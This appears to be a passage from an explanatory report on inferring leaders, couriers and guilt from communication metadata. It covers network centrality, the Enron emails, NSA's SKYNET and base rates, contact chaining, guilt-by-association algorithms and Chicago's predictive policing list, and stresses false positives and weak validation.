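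It is hard to tell a leader from a courier using call metadata alone. The direction and timing of calls may give some clues, for instance if one person always calls two others and never receives calls from them. But a courier also calls ahead to arrange deliveries, and a leader may wait for deputies to report. An analyst would probably need to know what the person said or carried.

Another approach is to look for people whose positions match. Two people are structurally equivalent if they have links to exactly the same others, ignoring any link between the two. B and C are structurally equivalent because each has a link to A and to nobody else outside the pair. B and E are not, because their contacts are different people. Looser definitions would treat B and E as equivalent because each belongs to a triangle in which someone else has the contact outside the triangle.

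The looser definitions are often closer to what people mean by a role. Two managers of different branches do the same job, although they manage different staff. If an analyst already knows that one of them is a manager, a match may be a useful clue about the other. But the match shows only that two positions look alike, not what the role is, since two clerks who report to the same manager would also match.

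### Rank in the Enron emails

Enron, an American energy company, collapsed in 2001 after a fraud, and US regulators later published many of its employees' emails. Researchers have since used them to test whether contact patterns reveal rank. According to EDRM's *Still on Dial-Up* (2025), the standard version contains roughly half a million messages from about 150 employees. It lacks all attachments and some messages removed at employees' request. It includes only those employees' mailboxes, so an email between two other people at Enron would normally be missing.

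The ground truth is also uncertain. *A Survey of Hierarchy Identification in Social Networks* (2018) describes Enron as having a well-defined structure, which researchers use to check their methods. But *Combining Machine Learning and Social Network Analysis to Reveal the Organizational Structures* (2019) notes that nobody has officially confirmed the hierarchy and that researchers have reconstructed only part of it. That paper also assumes the structure stayed the same for more than three years. If an employee was promoted during that time and started emailing like an executive, a correct inference could count as an error.

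Josephs, Peng and Crawford (2022), in *Communication network dynamics in a large organizational hierarchy*, list attempts since 2006 to infer Enron employees' rank from the number of emails, the balance between sent and received messages, and centrality. *A Comprehensive Gold Standard for the Enron Organizational Hierarchy* (Agarwal, Omuya and colleagues, 2012), a widely cited example, used degree centrality, a simple count of contacts, to infer which of two employees ranked higher. Josephs and colleagues report that this method did better than those based on the text of the emails, but add that contact patterns have their own shortcomings and that analysts should not ignore the language.

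*Network Analysis with the Enron Email Corpus* (2014) ranks employees by several measures of centrality and finds that the top ten places do not reflect the management hierarchy. Only two of the main executives appear in them. Kenneth Lay, the chairman and chief executive, came fourth for betweenness, and Greg Whalley, the president, came eighth for closeness, which measures how few steps a person needs to reach everyone else. The paper also scores employees by how well connected their contacts are, and the top eight on that measure were all women. It does not explain why, and notes that interpreting such rankings would require at least each employee's job title.

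Both findings can be true, because Agarwal and colleagues set an easier task. They took pairs in which one person was already known to outrank the other and asked only which one it was. Suppose that degree places the chief executive above any given employee 85% of the time. Among 149 other employees, about 22 would score higher than the chief executive, who would therefore miss the top ten. An investigator looking for the leader of an unknown group has the harder task, and can't be sure that the group has a single leader.

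### The September 11 hijackers in hindsight

The best-known map of a criminal network has an even bigger problem with its ground truth. In *Mapping Networks of Terrorist Cells* (2002), Valdis Krebs, an American consultant who studied company networks, used news reports to map the links among the 19 September 11 hijackers and the people around them. Mohamed Atta had the most links, but investigators had already identified him as the ringleader.

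The map helps explain how the hijackers knew each other, but it is weak evidence that anyone could have found them beforehand. Krebs started with the names of the 19, which someone looking for a plot in August 2001 would not have had. The links also came from reporters and police who already knew whom to investigate. They had good reason to look hardest for Atta's contacts, so his high score may partly reflect how much attention he received.

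The map also contains no innocent people for comparison. Shared flats, old school friendships and family ties connected many of the hijackers, but such ties connect millions of other people. To estimate a false positive rate, Krebs would have needed to map many similar groups that had not planned an attack and count how many produced a similar map. A fairer test would give the analyst only the records available before September 11 and would not identify the hijackers.

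Krebs also found that including a few meetings at which the hijackers coordinated their plans shortened the average path between two hijackers from 4.75 steps to 2.79. An analyst who missed those brief meetings would have seen a much looser group.

### Missing links, false links and careful leaders

In the seven-person network, one missing record can change who ranks first. Without the record of contact between G and D, G no longer connects the triangles, so G's betweenness falls from 9 to 0 and D's from 8 to 0. G, who had looked like the most important member, now seems to be an acquaintance of A's. A ranks first with a score of 2, because B and C still need A to reach G.

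A false record can do almost as much damage. If someone borrows A's phone to call D, the analyst will draw a direct link between A and D. The shortest paths between the triangles then bypass G, and G's betweenness again falls to 0. A false link between any other pair of people from different triangles would leave G with a score of 2 or less.

Not every error has this effect. If the analyst loses one of the eight links at random, there is a two in eight chance that it is one of G's, which would cut G's score from 9 to 0. Losing any of the other six leaves the score at 9. The average over all eight cases is 6.75, which looks like a mild decline, but the score in each case is either 0 or 9.

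Stephen Borgatti, Kathleen Carley and David Krackhardt studied such errors on a larger scale in *On the robustness of centrality measures under conditions of imperfect data* (2006). They generated random networks, deleted or added links and people at random, and compared the resulting centrality scores with the true ones. Accuracy declined smoothly and predictably as errors increased, and the pattern was similar across centrality measures. Dense networks were the most robust to most kinds of error, but sparse networks were more robust to missing links.

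This helps someone studying, say, friendships in a school where a few pupils forgot to fill in the survey, because the researcher can estimate how far the scores are likely to be off. But that estimate depends on the errors being random, and people who are hiding something are likely to leave out the contacts that matter most.

In *The Nature of Organized Crime Leadership*, Calderoni and Superchi (2019) built two networks for each of four Italian investigations of organized crime, one from wiretapped phone calls and one from meetings. They then used statistical models to identify the leaders from their positions in the networks. They point out that leaders have to balance security against efficiency. A leader gains influence by passing information between associates, but every phone call gives the police a chance to listen. Leaders may therefore prefer to meet in person, so an analyst who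 has only wiretaps may underestimate their importance. The person with the most phone calls may be a middle-ranking member who arranges things and reports to the boss in person.

The same thing can happen in the seven-person network. Add a boss, H, who talks only to G. H has a degree of 1, the lowest in the group, and a betweenness of 0. G's betweenness rises from 9 to 15, because G now also lies between H and the six members of the triangles. An analyst ranking people by centrality would put G first and H last, even if the records included every contact. If H and G meet only in person, H won't appear in the phone records.

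## Turning a match into a probability when the target is rare

Researchers who looked for leaders at Enron or in Italian crime groups knew there were leaders to find. An agency that searches a whole country's phone records for a few couriers has a much harder task, because almost everyone it examines is innocent. Even a method with a very low false positive rate can flag far more innocent people than guilty ones.

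### The formula for precision

Call the base rate *b*, the miss rate *m* and the false positive rate *f*. The system correctly flags a share *b*(1 − *m*) of the population and wrongly flags a share (1 − *b*)*f*, so:

precision = *b*(1 − *m*) / [*b*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *b*)*f*]

In the invented smuggling example, *b* was 2%, *m* was 20% and *f* was 5%. The formula gives 0.016 / (0.016 + 0.049), or about 25%, which matches the count in the table. If only one person in 10,000 were a smuggler and the error rates stayed the same, precision would fall to 0.16%.

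The same relationship is easier to see in odds:

odds after a flag = *b*/(1 − *b*) × (1 − *m*)/*f*

The second fraction is the likelihood ratio, which measures how strong a flag is as evidence. For the smugglers it is 0.8/0.05 = 16, so a flag turns odds of 1 to 49 into odds of 16 to 49. A test on known cases can estimate the likelihood ratio, but the base rate has to come from another source.

### SKYNET's search for couriers

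The best public example is an NSA program called SKYNET. Slides from June 2012, leaked by Snowden and published in The Intercept's *SKYNET* (2015), describe NSA analysts' attempt to find couriers for al-Qaeda's senior leaders. The analysts searched about 55 million "selectors" (phone identifiers) that had appeared in Pakistan and nowhere else except Afghanistan. They compared 80 features of each phone's travel, contacts and daily routine to find people who used their phones the way known couriers did, rather than tracing calls outward from known suspects. According to The Intercept (2015), another SKYNET presentation lists clues such as frequent changes of SIM card or handset, overnight trips, and a phone that only receives calls.

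The analysts had seven known courier identifiers, each a phone number paired with a SIM card's identity. For each of the seven, they trained the program on the other six and checked how highly it scored the one left out. For comparison they used 100,000 randomly chosen identifiers and assumed that none belonged to couriers.

Their first method averaged the known couriers' features and looked for phones close to that average. It had to flag 20% of the random phones to catch half of the couriers. They then tried a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. It still missed half of the couriers but reduced the false positive rate to 0.18%, or about 180 of the 100,000 random phones in the test. At that rate, 55 million phones would produce about 99,000 false alarms.

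Nextgov's *Did NSA’s Terrorist-Hunting SKYNET Computer Target Innocents?* (2016) gives 99,000 as the number of people the program could have mislabeled. That figure is a projection of mislabeled phone identifiers, and one person may have several. The NSA's slides give no sign that the agency acted on every phone above the threshold used for that projection. When the analysts ran the program on all 55 million identifiers, they reported on the 100 and the 500 with the highest scores.

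The slides also include a much lower false positive rate of 0.008%, again at a 50% miss rate. The analysts achieved it by adding training examples, which they found by searching intelligence reports for the word "courier" and keeping the mobile numbers with "interesting" travel patterns. Even this lower false positive rate would mean about 4,400 false alarms among 55 million phones.

The slides give no estimate of how many couriers there were, so neither rate is enough to calculate the precision. The table shows what the precision would be for four assumed numbers of couriers.

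| Real courier phones among 55 million | Couriers flagged | Precision at 0.18% | Precision at 0.008% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0.005% (1 in 19,800) | 0.1% (1 in 880) |
| 100 | 50 | 0.05% (1 in 1,980) | 1.1% (1 in 89) |
| 1,000 | 500 | 0.5% (1 in 199) | 10% (1 in 10) |
| 10,000 | 5,000 | 4.8% (1 in 21) | 53% (1 in 2) |

For half of the flags to be correct, Pakistan would have needed about 197,000 courier phones at the higher false-positive rate or 8,800 at the lower one. Both numbers seem implausible for couriers serving the leadership of a secretive organization. A flag is still strong evidence. At the lower rate its likelihood ratio is 0.5/0.00008 = 6,250, which few forms of circumstantial evidence could match. But if there were 1,000 courier phones, the odds that any given phone was a courier's were about 1 to 55,000 before the flag, so a flagged phone would still probably not be a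 courier's.

The error rates in the table are also less certain than they look. A rate of 0.008% is only eight of the 100,000 random phones, so chance alone could put the projected number of false alarms anywhere between about 1,900 and 8,700. The miss rate is even less certain. If the threshold was the score of the middle courier of the seven, it could plausibly miss anywhere from 18% to 82% of all couriers, even if the seven were a random sample.

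The true figure could be much higher than the 53% in the bottom row, which would favor the NSA. The eight supposed false alarms may have been real courier phones. If there really were 10,000 courier phones, the 100,000 random ones would include about 18 of them, and half of those would be enough to account for all eight.

### Whether the test was sound

The best-known criticism of SKYNET came from Patrick Ball, a data scientist at the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, who said that if the NSA had tested the program on the same records it used for training, "their assessment of the fit is completely bullshit." Many people quoted him without that condition. Nextgov reported that the NSA did not appear to have tested the program on new data.

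Ball's objection does not apply to the couriers, because the analysts held each one out before scoring it, a standard procedure called leave-one-out cross-validation. It may still apply to the random phones. The analysts used 100,000 of them for training and 100,000 for testing, but the slides do not say whether these were the same phones. If they were, the random forest could have learned that those particular phones did not belong to couriers, and the false positive rate, which matters most for precision, would look too low.

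SC Magazine reports a milder version of Ball's criticism, in which he called the random forest a good algorithm but considered the training data insufficient and unrepresentative and the validation inadequate. Holding out one courier at a time does not fix these problems, because the seven identifiers may have belonged to people who worked together, or to fewer than seven people. If two of the phones belonged to the same man, the program could find one after training on the other, and might still fail to recognize a courier from a different network.

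A technical report by Australia's DST Group, a defence research agency, explains that cross-validation assumes the cases are independent and come from the same distribution. Cross-validation cannot detect when this assumption is false, and may then give results that are too optimistic. Statistics course notes from Carnegie Mellon University list SKYNET as a project that failed to cross-validate properly, but students have to work out the flaw from a news article.

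The analysts had some evidence from outside the test. Of the 500 highest-scoring phones, 21 were already "tasked", meaning the NSA had selected them for surveillance. A random draw of 500 phones would have included 0.64 tasked phones on average, so the program did about 33 times better than chance. This is good evidence that the scores contained some information about whom the NSA was interested in.

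It's much weaker evidence that the program had found couriers. The Intercept reports that the visible part of the list included people supposedly linked to the Taliban, members of Pakistan's own spy agency and someone described only as a "Sikh Extremist". The NSA may also have started monitoring some of these phones because of the same travel habits that SKYNET scored. The slides don't show who was using the other 479.

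### The journalist with the highest score

Among phones that had travelled to both Peshawar and Lahore, the one with the highest score probably belonged to Ahmad Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad. The slide gives his watch-list number and describes him as a member of al-Qaeda and the Muslim Brotherhood who works for Al Jazeera. Zaidan "absolutely" denied belonging to either group.

Zaidan had interviewed Osama bin Laden several times and received tapes of bin Laden's messages for broadcast, so his travel and contacts may well have resembled a courier's. Other evidence supports the explanation that he was working as a journalist. In an August 2010 letter that US forces found in his compound, bin Laden discussed Zaidan's plans for a documentary and told his deputies to get Zaidan's questions. The Intercept concludes from the files that al-Qaeda members saw Zaidan as a journalist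 they were comfortable dealing with.

A false positive rate is an average over everyone in the test. A random sample of 100,000 Pakistani phones would contain very few reporters who cover the Taliban, so their false positive rate could be 20% or even 80% without noticeably changing the overall 0.18%.

Zaidan already had a watch-list number when the analysts made the slide, so SKYNET did not put him on the list. Some part of the government had apparently suspected him earlier. The presentation gives no evidence for the label. The analysts seem to have treated the match as a success, but it confirms the program's judgment only if the earlier suspicion was correct and had a different basis from the program's.

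### Whether the scores led to killings

Hayden did not mention SKYNET when he said "we kill people based on metadata," though the remark makes the Zaidan case look especially alarming. It covers two very different uses of phone records. One is to locate someone whom an agency already has good reason to suspect. The CIA tracked one of bin Laden's couriers partly through calling patterns, which helped it find bin Laden. The other is to pick an unknown person out of 55 million, where the low base rate most reduces the reliability of a match. ABC News notes that The Intercept, relying partly on a former drone operator, had reported two months before Hayden's remark that the government used phone data to track targets for lethal action. Tracking a target is closer to the first use.

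No public evidence shows that a SKYNET score alone triggered a strike. Zaidan sued the US government, alleging that the program's analysis had put him on a "kill list". Jurecic (2018), in *Document*, reported that Judge Rosemary Collyer let only his co-plaintiff, Bilal Abdul Kareem, proceed. Kareem, also a journalist, said he had narrowly survived five aerial attacks in Syria. Collyer dismissed Zaidan's claim because he had not plausibly connected SKYNET to a kill list. He had not alleged that the United States had attacked or targeted anyone on the SKYNET list.

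The program's design also suggests a human check. A summary accompanying ACLU's *SKYNET* (2015) describes automated analysis and "analytic triage" as separate processes. Just Security's *How Should International Law Deal With Doubt in the Era of Drones* considers it unlikely that SKYNET selected targets alone and more likely that metadata was one of several sources. It warns that doubt can enter at every stage and that officials may give the metadata too much weight. The drone program is secret, so the lack of public evidence is only modestly reassuring. Popular Science's *Can The NSA's Machines Recognize A Terrorist?* says outsiders do not know whether the NSA later refined or abandoned SKYNET.

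### Searches with known outcomes

Germany ran a large search of this kind after September 11, 2001, using personal records rather than phone data. Several of the hijackers had studied in Hamburg, and police wanted to find other "sleepers", terrorists living quietly until an attack. State police forces collected records from universities, residents' registration offices and the central register of foreigners. In North Rhine-Westphalia, they looked for Muslim men aged 18 to 40 from particular countries who were current or former students. A national file eventually held about 32,000 records from the state searches.

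In its 2006 ruling on the search, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court held that police may run such a search only when there is a concrete danger, and that a general threat after the attacks was not enough. The court noted that the search had not uncovered a single sleeper or led to charges against anyone it had picked out. The search's observed precision was therefore zero, but this does not prove that there were no sleepers. Police may have failed to recognize some in the file, and others may not have fitted the profile.

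Under a 2016 directive, EU member states screen air passengers by comparing airline booking records, called passenger name records (PNR), with police databases and preset criteria. A person must review each match before the authorities act on it. In 2019, automated processing flagged 0.59% of passengers, and the screening units passed on 0.11% to the competent authorities, such as the police. These are European Commission figures, cited in a letter from the EDPB, the body that brings together the EU's data protection authorities.

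For every million passengers, this means 5,900 flags, of which reviewers dropped about 81%, leaving about 1,100. In *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), the Court of Justice of the European Union likewise found that at least five out of six people identified by the automated processing in 2018 and 2019 were false positives. The court accepted that such errors limit the system's usefulness, but did not think they made it unsuitable for fighting terrorism and serious crime. In the court's view, its suitability depended mainly on whether the human review worked properly.

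The 0.59% is a share of all passengers, so it is little help in judging how many of the flags are right. The Commission nevertheless took the small shares as a sign that the system delivers targeted results. The 19% is the share of flags that a reviewer thought worth passing on. It is not the precision for finding terrorists or serious criminals, because the police may have found nothing.

### When a second look helps

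The best argument for screening is that a flag with low precision can still be useful if it only triggers a quick check. Suppose SKYNET ran at the 0.18% rate with 1,000 real courier phones, and flagged 500 of them and 99,000 others. If an analyst spent ten minutes on each flagged phone, the checks would take about 16,600 hours, roughly a year's work for ten people. That comes to 33 hours per courier phone found, which an intelligence agency might consider worthwhile.

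The argument holds only if the agency does not harm people before checking their cases. HMRC suspended payments first, then confirmed only 38% of its cases as ineligible. The check itself may also harm the person, even if it takes the agency little effort, when it involves reading their messages or questioning their employer.

The second look must also add new information. Suppose the analyst consults a separate source, such as reports from informants who know nothing about the phone data, and this check misses 10% of the couriers and wrongly keeps 1% of the innocent phones on the list. That leaves 450 courier phones and 990 others, so precision rises from 0.5% to 31%. Most of the remaining flags are still wrong, but the analyst now has 1,440 phones to investigate instead of 99,500.

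Suppose the analyst instead looks at a map of the phone's movements and judges whether they resemble a courier's. They probably will, because SKYNET flagged the phone for that resemblance. If the analyst passes 90% of the couriers' phones and 80% of the others, the review barely raises the probability that a phone that passes belongs to a courier.

| Stage | Courier phones | Other phones | Precision |
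|---|---|---|---|
| After the SKYNET flag | 500 | 99,000 | 0.5% |
| After a check against a separate source | 450 | 990 | 31% |
| After a check of the same travel data | 450 | 79,200 | 0.6% |

The separate source has a likelihood ratio of 0.9/0.01 = 90, and the map has one of 0.9/0.8, or about 1.1. An agency can multiply the likelihood ratios of two checks only if it has measured the second among people the first has already flagged. An analyst who rejects 99% of randomly chosen phones may reject only 20% of those SKYNET selected.

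The overlap can be hard to see when a source looks separate, as a watch list does. If an official added Zaidan to the list because of his travel and contacts, checking his SKYNET score against it would count the same evidence twice. Both checks also raise the overall miss rate from 50% to 55%, because they remove some real couriers and recover none of those the program missed.

### How to test a screening system

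A sound test uses cases that were left out of training, preferably from a different group or a later period. The DST Group report recommends modifying cross-validation when the data has a structure that the ordinary form ignores. For SKYNET, this could mean holding out a whole courier network instead of one phone, or training on couriers known in 2010 and testing on those identified in 2011. Seven identifiers are far too few for either. Schneier's *Data Mining for Terrorists Doesn't Work* cites a US National Research Council report that found a lack of training data in counterterrorism generally.

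The people who decide whether each test case is a courier should not see the system's score or rely on the features it uses. The phone numbers that the NSA took from intelligence reports do not meet this standard, because the analysts kept only those with "interesting" travel. This excluded couriers who travelled like everyone else. If the analysts also tested SKYNET on these numbers, which the slides leave unclear, the program would have seemed better at finding couriers than it was.

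The agency should then measure precision at the threshold it uses. The published SKYNET error rates apply to a threshold that catches half of the known couriers, so they don't apply to a list of the top 500. The direct method is to investigate a random sample of flagged cases until the status of each is clear. If about a quarter of the flags are correct, a sample of 400 would usually give an estimate within four percentage points. Following up only the most suspicious cases would overstate precision, and counting only the cases that close quickly can bias the estimate in either direction.

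Complaints can also reveal errors, as they did for HMRC, but only if people know about the decision. Someone secretly flagged as a courier cannot object, so the analysts may never learn that the flag was wrong. The National Research Council's report recommended "meaningful redress" for people wrongly harmed by such programs.

Finally, estimating the miss rate requires a sample of unflagged cases. This is simple when the property is fairly common. If 2% of the families that HMRC did not flag had moved abroad, a random sample of 1,000 would include about 20 of them. It is almost impossible in practice for couriers. If 500 missed courier phones were among 55 million, an agency would have to investigate about 1.1 million unflagged phones to find ten. If it investigated 10,000 and found none, there could still be as many as 16,500 couriers among the rest, at the usual 95% confidence limit.

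A more practical method is to wait until arrests, informants or captured documents expose new couriers, and then check how many of them the system had already flagged. This will probably overestimate the share of couriers the system flags if careless couriers are easier both to catch and to flag.

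## Using a person's contacts as evidence

An older method than SKYNET's starts with a known suspect and examines the suspect's contacts. Treating such a link as a sign that the contact shares the suspect's role or intent is called guilt by association. The name suggests a fallacy, but a link can be real evidence. The argument runs as follows:

1. Suspects associate with other suspects.
2. This person has a link to a suspect.
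3. So this person is probably involved too.

### Testing the premises

The first premise is often true, but it doesn't support the conclusion by itself. Suppose a city of a million people has a ring of 100 smugglers, each of whom phones ten other smugglers and 65 outsiders. Every smuggler has a link to another smuggler, so the premise holds. But if no outsider is in contact with more than one smuggler, 6,500 outsiders also have such a link. Only 100 of the 6,600 people with a link to a smuggler (1.5%) are smugglers themselves.

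The link still raises the chance that someone is a smuggler from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 66, which may justify a closer look. It is stronger evidence when fewer innocent people share it. A call to a smuggler's private second phone tells investigators more than a call to the garage where he works, because half the neighborhood may call the garage.

The premise can also be partly circular. If police investigate the friends of suspects and ignore everyone else, they will find most of their new offenders among those friends.

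The second premise can be false because the record is wrong, for example if someone else borrowed the phone, or because the link means very little. Two people may belong to the same 200-member chat group without ever having communicated. Similarly, an AI agent may have access to a message board where other agents plan an attack but never use it. The first person may also be innocent, in which case a link to them isn't evidence of bad intent.

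Under US law, a link to a suspect is not enough on its own to justify a search. In *Ybarra v. Illinois* (1979), police had a warrant to search a tavern where they expected the bartender to have heroin for sale, and they also searched the customers. The U.S. Supreme Court held that "mere propinquity to others independently suspected of criminal activity" does not give police probable cause to search someone. Ybarra, one of the customers, did have heroin, but police had no good reason to think so at the time. The court heard at oral argument that an officer had found six foil packets of it on a second search, and that the prosecutor had conceded there was no probable cause. The rule has limits. In *Maryland v. Pringle* (2003), the court allowed police to arrest all three men in a car that contained cocaine.

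### Why linked people resemble each other

People may resemble their contacts because they choose similar friends (homophily), influence each other, or share the same surroundings. Shalizi and Thomas (2010), in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*, illustrate this with the question parents ask about whether you would jump off a bridge if your friend did. If Joey jumps and Ian does too, they may have met through a love of roller coasters, and the same taste for thrills may make them both jump. Joey's example may have inspired Ian. Or they may both be on the Tacoma Narrows Bridge in 1940 and jump because it is collapsing.

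Suppose the records show who is friends with whom and who jumped when, but not who likes thrills. Joey's jump on Monday suggests that he is a thrill-seeker. Because thrill-seekers befriend each other, it also suggests that his friend Ian is one, which makes Ian more likely to jump on Tuesday even if he never hears about Joey's jump. In the records, jumping would appear to spread from friend to friend, just as it would if it were contagious.

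Shalizi and Thomas prove that no analysis of such records can separate contacts' influence on each other from unrecorded similarities between them without further assumptions. Recording more traits helps only if those traits capture the relevant similarities. One study they discuss matched users of an instant-messaging service on 46 characteristics before estimating how much friends influenced each other, but a characteristic it didn't include could still have explained part of the result.

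Shalizi and Thomas also tested a way to distinguish influence from similarity. If Ian names Joey as a friend but Joey doesn't name Ian, influence should run mainly from Joey to Ian, while similarity would seem to have the same effect in both directions. They ran 5,000 simulations of 400 people who chose similar friends but did not influence each other. The difference between the two directions should have been positive in about half of the runs. It was positive in about 77%, so the test would often have detected influence that did not exist.

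*Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017) describes two students who become friends because both have recently been injured, and whose weight then changes because of their injuries. It adds that social network data is very unlikely to include enough information to rule out such explanations.

An analyst who only wants to predict behavior may not care which explanation is right, since contacts resemble each other under all three. The explanation matters more for a claim about intent. If two men in a poor port town both smuggle, the calls between them may add little evidence beyond their address. If two people became friends through football, they may have nothing else in common. The explanation also matters for prevention, because stopping Joey will stop Ian only if Joey influences him.

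### Algorithms that spread suspicion

A program can spread suspicion through a whole network. In label propagation, everyone has a score from 0 to 1. Known suspects stay at 1 and people known to be innocent stay at 0. The program repeatedly replaces every other score with the average score of that person's contacts:

score(*i*) ← (1/*n*) × Σ score(*j*)

Here *n* is the number of contacts *i* has, and the sum covers all of them.

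Suppose A has phoned B, and B has phoned C. A is a known smuggler with a score of 1, and B and C start at 0. B's score becomes the average of A's and C's, which is 0.5. C's only contact is B, so C's score also becomes 0.5. B then rises to 0.75, C follows, and both scores approach 1. If no one in the network is known to be innocent, everyone linked to A by any chain of contacts ends up with A's score. If C is known to be innocent, C stays at 0 and B settles at 0.5.

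A common remedy is to mix the contacts' average with the person's starting score. With equal weight on each, B ends at 0.29 and C at 0.14. With 90% of the weight on the average, B ends at 0.76 and C at 0.68. The calls don't determine which weight is right, and none of these scores is a probability.

Belief propagation does use probabilities. Each person *i* sends each contact *j* a "message", a pair of numbers showing how well *i*'s situation fits with *j* being a smuggler and with *j* being innocent:

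message from *i* to *j* about status *x* = Σ φ(*y*) × ψ(*y*, *x*) × (messages to *i* about *y* from everyone except *j*)

The sum covers the two possible statuses *y* of person *i*. φ(*y*) is the starting probability of that status, before the program considers any links, and ψ(*y*, *x*) measures how compatible the two statuses are. The rule leaves out *j*'s message to *i* so that *j*'s influence isn't sent straight back to *j*. To get someone's final probability, the program multiplies their starting probability for each status by all the messages they receive about it, then rescales the two results to add up to 1.

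Suppose B is linked to A, a known smuggler, and to C, whose status is unknown. B and C each start with a 1% chance of being a smuggler, and ψ is 0.9 when two linked people have the same status and 0.1 when they differ. A's message to B is 0.9 for "smuggler" and 0.1 for "innocent", which favors guilt by 9 to 1. C's message to B is 0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.1 = 0.108 for "smuggler" and 0.892 for "innocent", which favors innocence by about 8 to 1. The two messages almost cancel out, so B's probability of being a smuggler rises only to 1.1%.

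The table shows how much the results for the same two calls depend on the analyst's choices.

| Method | B | C |
|---|---|---|
| Label propagation, nobody known to be innocent | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Label propagation, 90% weight on contacts | 0.76 | 0.68 |
| Label propagation, 50% weight on contacts | 0.29 | 0.14 |
| Belief propagation, 50% starting probability | 90% | 82% |
| Belief propagation, 1% starting probability | 1.1% | 0.2% |

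In the last row, C ends up below the 1% starting point because C's only contact is almost certainly innocent. An analyst who starts at 50% because nothing is known about B and C in effect assumes that half the population are smugglers. Real networks also contain loops, such as three friends who all know each other. Belief propagation is then only approximate, because the same evidence can travel around the loop and count more than once.

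### Pizzerias and helplines

An analyst who treats contacts as evidence can end up suspecting unrelated people because they called the same busy phone number. Suppose three known smugglers order from the same pizzeria, and the analyst has only the smugglers' phone records. If each call multiplies the pizzeria's odds of guilt by 9, the three calls raise those odds from 1:99 to 729:99, a probability of 88%. If the analyst then adds an ordinary customer whose only known contact is the pizzeria, that customer's probability of guilt rises from 1% to 4%.

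The pizzeria's full records would correct this, just as a taxi dispatcher's full records would show that he is a dispatcher. Another solution is to remove busy numbers or give them less weight. This works well for a national helpline, whose callers usually have no connection to each other. It works less well for a village doctor, a small mosque or a lawyer who defends several smugglers. Their numbers may get no more calls than a sociable private person's, so no cutoff will remove all of them without also removing some people who matter.

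### Contact chaining and what it achieved

The NSA's domestic phone records program, which Snowden revealed in 2013, used a simpler method called contact chaining. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent US government watchdog, described it in a 2014 report. Before analysts could search from a "seed", usually a phone number, one of 22 designated officials had to find a reasonable suspicion, based on specific facts, that the seed was associated with a terrorist organization. The software then retrieved the numbers in contact with the seed (one hop), the contacts of those numbers (two hops) and the contacts of those contacts (three hops).

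Nobody had to suspect anything about the people along the way, and there were a great many of them. If each number has 75 new contacts, the totals are:

- one hop: 75
- two hops: 75² = 5,625
- three hops: 75³ = 421,875

The NSA used around 300 seeds in 2012. On the same assumption, the board calculated that the results would include more than 120 million phone numbers. This is probably too high for most groups of seeds, since friends share many contacts and their chains would overlap. Busy numbers, however, increase the total. A suspect who phones a pizzeria with 10,000 customers is two hops from all of them, which is more people than the board assumed at two hops. The NSA removed some "high volume" numbers for similar reasons.

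Between May 2006 and May 2009, the agency sent the FBI and other agencies 277 reports containing about 2,900 numbers as leads; it did not treat everyone within three hops as a suspect. The board reviewed the 12 cases that the intelligence agencies presented as successes for the program. It found no case in which the program had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation or had directly helped to discover an unknown plot or disrupt an attack.

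The program had arguably identified one unknown suspect. In 2007, the NSA found that a San Diego phone number was indirectly connected to a number in Somalia associated with the militant group al-Shabaab. The FBI traced the San Diego number to Basaaly Moalin, whom it had investigated before and dropped for lack of information. A court later convicted Moalin and three other men of sending money to the group, but not of planning an attack. The board thought the FBI might well have found Moalin anyway, because his number had also come up in other investigations.

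In most of the other cases, the phone records repeated what the FBI already knew. After the FBI uncovered a 2009 plot to bomb the New York subway, the program identified a phone number belonging to one of the plotters, Adis Medunjanin, whom the FBI had already connected to the plot. In five cases, the records helped investigators by showing no contact between a foreign suspect or plot and anyone in the United States. This can keep investigators from wasting effort, though plotters may communicate in ways that leave no phone record.

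Supporters had a better example from before the program existed. In early 2000, the future September 11 hijacker Khalid al-Mihdhar phoned an al-Qaeda safe house in Yemen from San Diego. The NSA was listening but did not have the caller's number. A single link to the house would have been very valuable, since few people in the United States had any reason to call it. But the board pointed out that the government could have asked phone companies for records of calls to and from the safe house's number. The example supports checking a suspect's direct contacts, but it doesn't show any need to collect everyone's records or trace contacts out to three hops.

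### Chicago's list and the spread of shootings

In 2013, Chicago police tried using links between people to prevent gun violence. A statistical model based on who had been arrested with whom produced a Strategic Subjects List of the 426 people it ranked as most at risk. District commanders received the names and decided what to do about them.

*Predictions put into practice* (Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, 2016), an evaluation of the pilot by the research organization RAND, compared people on the list with similar people who were not on it. Those on the list were no more or less likely to become victims of a shooting or homicide, but they were more likely to be arrested for a shooting. Saunders and colleagues suggest that some officers may have used the list to find suspects for unsolved shootings.

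The evaluation tested whether being on the list changed what happened to people, so it doesn't show that the predictions were wrong. The model could have picked the right people even if the police failed to protect them. The extra arrests aren't good evidence that the model was right either. If officers look for suspects on the list, they will arrest more people on it, whether or not those people are more likely to have shot anyone.

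The common description of the list as guilt by association applies mainly to its early version. According to the Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models* (2020), the model no longer used arrests alongside other high-risk people by its fifth version, although the police training material still said it did. The later version scored people on factors such as their age at their latest arrest and how many times they had been shot. It covered everyone arrested in the previous four years, convicted or not. By July 2018, 399,412 people had a score.

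Some police misunderstood the score. Records identified 16.3% of the people with a score as confirmed gang members, but one district commander thought about 95% were members or associates, and an intelligence officer thought all of them were. The score estimated a person's risk of becoming a "party to violence", meaning the victim or the offender in a shooting, within 18 months, so someone could get a high score because they were likely to be shot. Yet district commanders may have used it as one of ten criteria for choosing repeat offenders for tougher prosecution. The department ended the program in November 2019.

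The best evidence that contacts can predict violence also comes from Chicago. In *Modeling Contagion Through Social Networks to Explain and Predict Gunshot Violence in Chicago* (2017), Ben Green, Thibaut Horel and Andrew Papachristos studied a network of 138,163 people, in which two people were linked if police had arrested them together. There were 11,123 shootings of people in the network between 2006 and early 2014. Their model attributed 63% of these to contagion from earlier shootings. On average, a victim was shot 125 days after the contact the model identified as the most likely source.

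The researchers then used the model to pick out the 1% of people at highest risk each day. Using both contagion and demographic information, this group included 6.5% of shooting victims, compared with 4.3% using demographics alone. People in the network had about a 1% chance of being shot in a given year, so someone who stayed in the top group all year would have had a chance of about 6%. That risk is serious enough to justify offering help, but about 94% of such people would not be shot that year.

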